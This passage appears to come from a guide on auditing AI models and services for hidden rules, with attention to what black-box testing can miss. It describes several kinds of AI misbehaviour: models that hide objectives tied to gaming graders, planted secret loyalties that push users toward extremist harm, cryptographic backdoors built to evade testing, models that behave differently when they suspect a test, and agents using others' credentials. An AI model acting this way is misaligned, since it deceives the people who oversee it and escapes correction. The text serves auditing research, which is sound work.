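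If a service doesn't name the model, an auditor can use questions that different models tend to answer differently. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of items such as letters, numbers or colours. Even when asked to choose at random, models pick some items more often than others. Five questions, sent 50 times each, were usually enough to tell 16 models apart, and a test cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they analysed. Some models also failed the test when the system prompt or settings changed, so a failure doesn't prove that the service swapped the model.

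An auditor can use the same answers to estimate what share of requests went to another model. Suppose the advertised model picks the number 7 in 80 percent of replies and the suspected substitute picks it in 30 percent. If the service picks it in 65 percent, about 30 percent of the requests went to the substitute. With only 50 replies, the true share could be anywhere from near zero to over half, while 1,000 replies narrow the estimate to within about 6 percentage points.

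When routing depends on the message, the auditor has to put the question about numbers in the same message as the suspect text. The auditor can then use placebo texts to check whether the surrounding words alone change the choice.

### Differences between accounts

Two people can get different answers to the same message even when no rule targets its content. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n'utilise pas une seule IA* (March 2026) explains that two people using ChatGPT at the same moment may get different models, depending on their prompts and habits. Companies also introduce features in stages. OpenAI, for example, announced extra safety checks for GPT-5.6 in its API and Codex first, with ChatGPT to follow. Location can matter too, which is why Citizen Lab's WeChat tests needed an account with a mainland Chinese phone number. An assistant's memory can also bring facts from old chats into a new one.

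An account's history is the hardest of these to control because the audit itself adds to it. OpenAI's extra checks depend partly on the account's recent activity. According to Vaughan, repeated flags in Codex can cause OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests, whatever they are about. An auditor who sends 100 borderline questions about computer security may therefore be testing a weaker model without knowing it.

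To separate these causes, the auditor can open several new accounts of each type and have every account send both suspect and placebo messages. Anything that affects all of an account's messages equally, such as a different model, then largely cancels out when the auditor compares the two kinds. Memory should be off and the order of the messages random. The accounts should also use the same version of the app during the same hours, and each account's phone number, payment card and internet connection should be in the same country.

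Suppose an auditor suspects a rule about Ingrid Solvang, the town councillor, and uses 16 accounts. Each one sends 200 requests about her and 200 about placebo councillors. The table shows how many percentage points higher the refusal rate is for Solvang on each account, with invented figures:

| Type of account | Four accounts of this type |
|---|---|
| Norway, free | 22, 29, 19, 25 |
| Norway, paid | 27, 21, 24, 30 |
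| Canada, free | 3, −4, 1, 5 |
| Canada, paid | −2, 4, 0, −3 |

The special treatment depends on the country, not the subscription. If the first row had been 24, 1, 27 and −2, accounts of the same type would have received different treatment, most likely because of a staged rollout or an experiment.

The analysis treats each account as one observation, because anything peculiar to an account can affect all its messages. With three accounts in each of two groups, there are only 20 ways to divide the six, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.1. With four accounts per group, the minimum is about 0.03. In the example, all eight Norwegian accounts have larger gaps than all eight Canadian ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

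Testing with more accounts also makes it easier to find a rule that a company has introduced for only some users. If the rule applies to one account in ten, an auditor with a single account will miss it nine times in ten, while an auditor with 16 accounts has an 81 percent chance of having at least one affected account.

The auditor should send placebos at the start, middle and end. If the answers change on one account but not on the others, the company has probably started treating that account differently. New accounts can't reveal a rule that depends on months of use, so the auditor also needs volunteers to send the same messages from accounts they have used that long.

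### When the company recognises the auditor

A company could also deliberately treat an auditor differently from other users. A fixed set of prompts is easy to recognise because the same texts keep arriving, often from the same account. Miao and colleagues consider a dishonest reseller that inspects each message, then sends suspected test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one.

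A company can also make testing harder without intending to. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Chauvin and colleagues' one-token test therefore stopped working there, but it still worked on OpenAI's own API. Nothing suggests that OpenAI made the change to hinder auditors.

New prompts are the best protection against a company that recognises the auditor's questions. Wang and colleagues, who identify models by their choice of tools, found that a substitute trained to imitate the real model passed on the test questions used in its training but failed on new ones. A company that recognised every question could still copy the real model's answers exactly, so the auditor should keep the questions private and replace them regularly. *KBF* (2026) can keep supplying new questions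 by drawing on facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, including those it consistently gets wrong.

Using new prompts in each audit makes results from different dates harder to compare, so an auditor can reuse half of the prompts and rewrite the other half each time on the same topics. If answers to the reused prompts stay steady while answers to the new ones change, the company may be recognising the old prompts. To check, the auditor can send the old prompts and close rewordings of them on the same day, with placebo prompts and their rewordings for comparison.

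The messages should also come from accounts with no visible link to the auditor and arrive at an ordinary user's pace. Ordinary-looking messages also help if the model itself behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Zhu and colleagues' test follows this approach, but they have not tried it against a company that knows exactly how it works. Such a company could use the real model only for prompts where it expects the substitute's replies to look unusual.

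## What a clean audit does not rule out

An audit is clean if the auditor ran every planned test and found no special treatment. The value of that result depends on how many inputs the auditor tried, how they chose them, and whether their methods would have caught a hidden rule if one existed.

### How rare a rule could still be

Suppose a rule fires on a share $p$ of the messages an auditor might send. The chance that $n$ independent messages all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the auditor can't exclude with 95 percent confidence:

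$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An auditor who sends 300 messages and sees nothing odd can therefore say that the rule fires on less than about 1 percent of messages of that kind. If it fires on one in 10,000, an audit of 10,000 messages will miss it 37 percent of the time, and cutting that risk to 5 percent takes about 30,000 messages. Fable 5's original research safeguard affected 0.03 percent of traffic, so reaching the same 5 percent risk would have taken about 10,000 messages, and the auditor would still have had to recognise a weakened reply.

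The bound covers only inputs like those tested. Ten thousand clean replies about cooking do not bound how often an assistant refuses messages about a particular politician. Suppose one message in 1,000 mentions that politician and the assistant refuses 70 percent of those. An auditor who samples ordinary messages needs about 4,300 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such refusal. An auditor who already suspects a rule about the politician can reach the same chance with three messages that mention the politician.

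Companies have the same difficulty with their own models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that some serious failures may be too rare to show up in ordinary use, or may occur only under conditions that its existing tests don't cover. The company therefore gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for such failures. Among other things, these agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task.

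The 3/n bound works for events that never happen without the rule, such as ChatGPT's error on "David Mayer". If the assistant also refuses some harmless requests at random, the auditor has to bound the difference in refusal rates between the suspect name and a placebo. With 5 refusals in 100 messages for each, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points. That excludes a rule that adds 20 points to the refusal rate, but not one that adds 5.

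### The auditing game

Before AuditBench, Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) described a game in which four teams of researchers looked for a behaviour planted in a model. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the automated graders that developers use in training, including by exploiting 52 supposed mistakes in their grading. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so the model might add some to an omelette. It had also learned not to reveal why it did such things.

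The teams first investigated freely. The organisers then told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and any other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams answered correctly by finding the small part of the training data that described the graders' biases, after which they could read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which failed, was the only one without access to the training data.

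Chatting with the model did turn up clues. Auditors catalogued many odd replies, and the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they began its reply for it in the form of private notes, it sometimes revealed that it was deliberately not mentioning the graders. An outsider could have reported the chocolate habit without any of the training data. The hard part was seeing that it belonged with 51 other habits, and an outsider who misses that connection doesn't know where else to look.

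The game is weak evidence that access matters, as Anthropic warns. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without the data. The setup also favoured the teams with data, because a small set of documents explained the model's problem, which may not be true of a real model.

### A loyalty that appears in one situation

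*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested auditing methods on a much narrower behaviour. The models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. In other conversations they behaved like ordinary assistants.

Lamerton and Roger built models of three sizes, each loyal to one politician when talking to users with extreme views. They gave each model 200 conversations about that politician with such users, and all three showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of them. It appeared in at most 2.5 percent of conversations where the user's views were not extreme, and in at most one conversation in 100 about a different politician.

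They then tried five fixed techniques, each with ten prepared prompts sent three times. One was to ask the model directly about its loyalty, and the other four were to have it continue a text, as the special prompting methods in AuditBench do. A judge model flagged suspicious replies, and the researchers checked each flag by hand, which mattered because models questioned this way often invent secret objectives. They confirmed 71 of the 106 flags.

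| What the auditor knew in advance | Highest detection rate, any technique and model size |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The situation that brings out the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 17% |
| Both the situation and the politician | 33% |

Each rate comes from only 30 answers. Zero detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 11 percent if the answers are independent. If the three answers to each prompt tend to agree, the effective sample size is closer to ten, and the upper limit rises to about 26 percent. Combining the five techniques gives 150 answers for each model at each level of knowledge, which lowers the upper limit to 2 percent if the answers are independent. So the techniques might succeed occasionally, but an auditor who knew neither the politician nor the situation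 would be unwise to rely on them.

Most of the prompts asked the model about its loyalty instead of putting it in the situation where the loyalty appears. An auditor who played an extreme supporter of the politician the model was loyal to would have been much more likely to discover the loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, the automated auditor. Its scores for the altered models were much like its scores for ordinary ones until they gave it both the politician and the situation. With full hints, people who read the transcripts found the loyalty in 40, 50 and 40 percent of 20 conversations with the small, medium and large models.

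The full hints also caused false positives. The smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70 percent of its 20 conversations when it had no planted loyalty, compared with 40 percent for the altered version. Petri was playing an angry extremist, and a weak model may go along with almost anyone who pushes hard enough. The untrained models scored zero on the five fixed techniques, so the false positives came from the role-play. An auditor who had run Petri only on the unaltered small model would have reported a loyalty that didn't exist.

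Other politicians make good placebos here. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed techniques on the medium model with full hints, they detected the loyalty in 18 percent of 50 answers about the favoured politician and in 4 to 8 percent of answers about each of four others. With only four placebos, the outlier test described earlier can't give a p-value below 0.2. The conversations prepared in advance are far stronger evidence, with rates of about 70 percent for the favoured politician and at most 1 percent for the others.

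To find such a loyalty without hints, an auditor would have to try combinations of people and situations. Testing 100 people in 20 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 40,000 long conversations. Five conversations per pair would cut the total to 10,000 and still give a 92 percent chance of catching a loyalty that shows up 40 percent of the time, but the auditor would then have to retest every hit against placebos. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the candidates whom someone would have the strongest reason to favour.

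A clean result should lower an observer's suspicion only as far as the audit was likely to find something. If the prior probability of a rule is $\pi$ and the audit detects such rules with probability $d$, then after a clean audit with no risk of false alarms

$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + 1 - \pi}$$

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance, before an audit, that an assistant has a hidden rule. If the audit would catch 35.5 percent of such rules, the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 caught planted behaviours through plain chat in AuditBench, a clean result lowers that chance to 6.7 percent. If it would catch 85 percent, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.6 percent. If the audit cannot find the rule, the chance stays at 10 percent, however many messages the auditor sends.

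### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that lets whoever planted it control the model's output by adding something to the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) proves that cryptography can be used to build a backdoor for which $d$ is practically zero for every possible black-box test.

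Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a short string called a signature from any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new message in any realistic amount of time. The planter takes an ordinary model and adds a step that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the model gives the output the planter wants. Otherwise, it gives its original output.

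An auditor who can query both the original model and the altered one would still have to forge a digital signature to find a single input on which they differ. The proof therefore needs only the assumption that secure signatures exist. Nobody has proved that assumption, but online banking and secure websites depend on it.

Signatures also protect the backdoor after someone has seen it work. A signature is valid only for the message it was made for, so copying it into another message does nothing, whereas anyone who saw a fixed password could reuse it.

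The second result covers auditors who can read the whole model. In certain simple models, the early weights are random numbers and only the last layer is trained on data. The planter can draw those random numbers in a special way that even someone with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell from ordinary random numbers, assuming certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

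The paper is about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so applying it to language models takes some argument. The signature construction carries over easily, because its proof doesn't depend on what happens inside the original model. Software around a chatbot could check each message for a signature, which can be under 100 characters long. But someone who could read that software might notice the check, so this result limits only black-box audits. The second result doesn't carry over, because its proof requires the early weights to stay as the planter drew them, and developers of language models train all the layers.

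The theorem matters less for the rules that most audits look for. A signature backdoor responds only to someone who holds the key, so black-box testing can't certify that an assistant has no backdoor for its maker or for an intruder. But a rule about Tibet, a rival ferry company or customers who want to leave has to respond to messages that ordinary people write, and an auditor can write those messages too. Testing can therefore find rules that affect the public, though a narrow one may take more messages than the auditor can send.

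### Models that suspect a test

The arithmetic so far assumes that a model treats the auditor's messages like anyone else's. On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

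Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. An auditor who searches a model's written reasoning for a hidden rule, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1's refusals, may therefore find less evidence in newer models even when the rule exists.

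A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes a more direct measurement from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card doesn't estimate how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed. Outsiders can't make that estimate themselves because they have no access to the internal state.

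Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives figures for a test of whether a coding agent respects warnings. The success rate was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real sessions.

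The model's success seems to have depended on what it thought the test was for. When it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results a lot in opposite directions.

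A small experiment on a newer model points the other way. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. It used a different task from OpenAI's, so both results can be right. Together they make it risky to assume that a clean result for one model would hold for its successor.

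Ordinary name-swap audits give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than these agent tests do. Hsu and Arnesen studied long tasks, and OpenAI says that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that a task is artificial. In a name-swap audit, each message starts a new chat, so the model never sees the other 39 names. A single message can still look like a test if it is oddly tidy or has no plausible purpose. Auditors can reduce this risk by collecting real requests from volunteers and changing only the name.

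Auditors can also measure the effect of announcing a test. Suppose an assistant refuses requests about Ingrid Solvang, the town councillor, 26 points more often than requests about placebo councillors. The auditor resends both sets with a line saying that this is a fairness test. If the gap shrinks to 5 points, the assistant treats announced tests differently, and a clean result from any test it might recognise deserves less trust. If there was no gap and the line changes nothing, the check is uninformative, since the assistant may either have no rule or have suspected a test all along.

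### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues conclude from such limits that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which change to an input would change the output most, instead of guessing. The auditor can also look for concepts in the model's internal computations, or briefly retrain the model to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns. Documents and training data help the auditor decide what to look for. Companies worry that wider access would leak their models, but Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the company's premises or through an interface that runs these methods without handing over the weights.

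AuditBench is the best evidence in favour of black-box auditing. Its investigator did better with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts than with tools that read the audited model's internals. This suggests that a few hundred well-chosen questions are more useful than access to weights that the auditor doesn't know how to use.

But the reply has weak points. Most consumer apps don't allow the strongest black-box tools. The ranking also depends on how good the tools are, since the rebuilt steering tool later did better on some of the same models than the best black-box tool had done overall. AuditBench also did not test access to training data, which the three successful teams in Anthropic's game relied on.

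In that game, tools for reading the model's internals mattered less than they first seemed to. The fastest team used one to find the revealing training documents after 90 minutes of work by a single researcher. Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data, with the same query, worked equally well. The internal tool did better when the auditor started from a symptom. Searching the data for the chocolate omelette found only recipes, while the tool showed that the model was processing ideas about graders' biases as it wrote a recipe.

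The secret loyalty was also detectable in the training data. Lamerton and Roger sampled 100 random training conversations from each of several mixtures and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each one looked. When 12.5 percent of a mixture was planted to instill the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. At about 3 percent, one of the three worst-rated conversations was. These samples are tiny, but a single planted conversation would be enough to start an investigation, and Haiku needed no hint about the politician. Lamerton and Roger caution that someone could design training data to get past such a check.

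Some outsiders are now getting this kind of access. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, they can see model checkpoints, source code and training data. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from them, but not unfavourable findings. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

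More access to a model doesn't by itself make a clean audit conclusive. Anthropic, which has full access to its own models, concluded in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, agrees with that conclusion but argues that Anthropic's report often gives weak evidence that its methods would have caught a misaligned model.

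An outside auditor can supply some of that evidence by repeating the earlier check with planted instructions on several assistants. A colleague secretly chooses which assistants get an instruction, and the auditor examines them all with the same methods and number of messages as in the real audit. If the auditor finds 6 of 20 planted rules, the report of a clean result on the real assistant should include that figure, the number of messages and the topics they covered. Rules planted by instruction may be easier to find than rules in the weights, so 30 percent may overestimate how often the audit finds a hidden rule.
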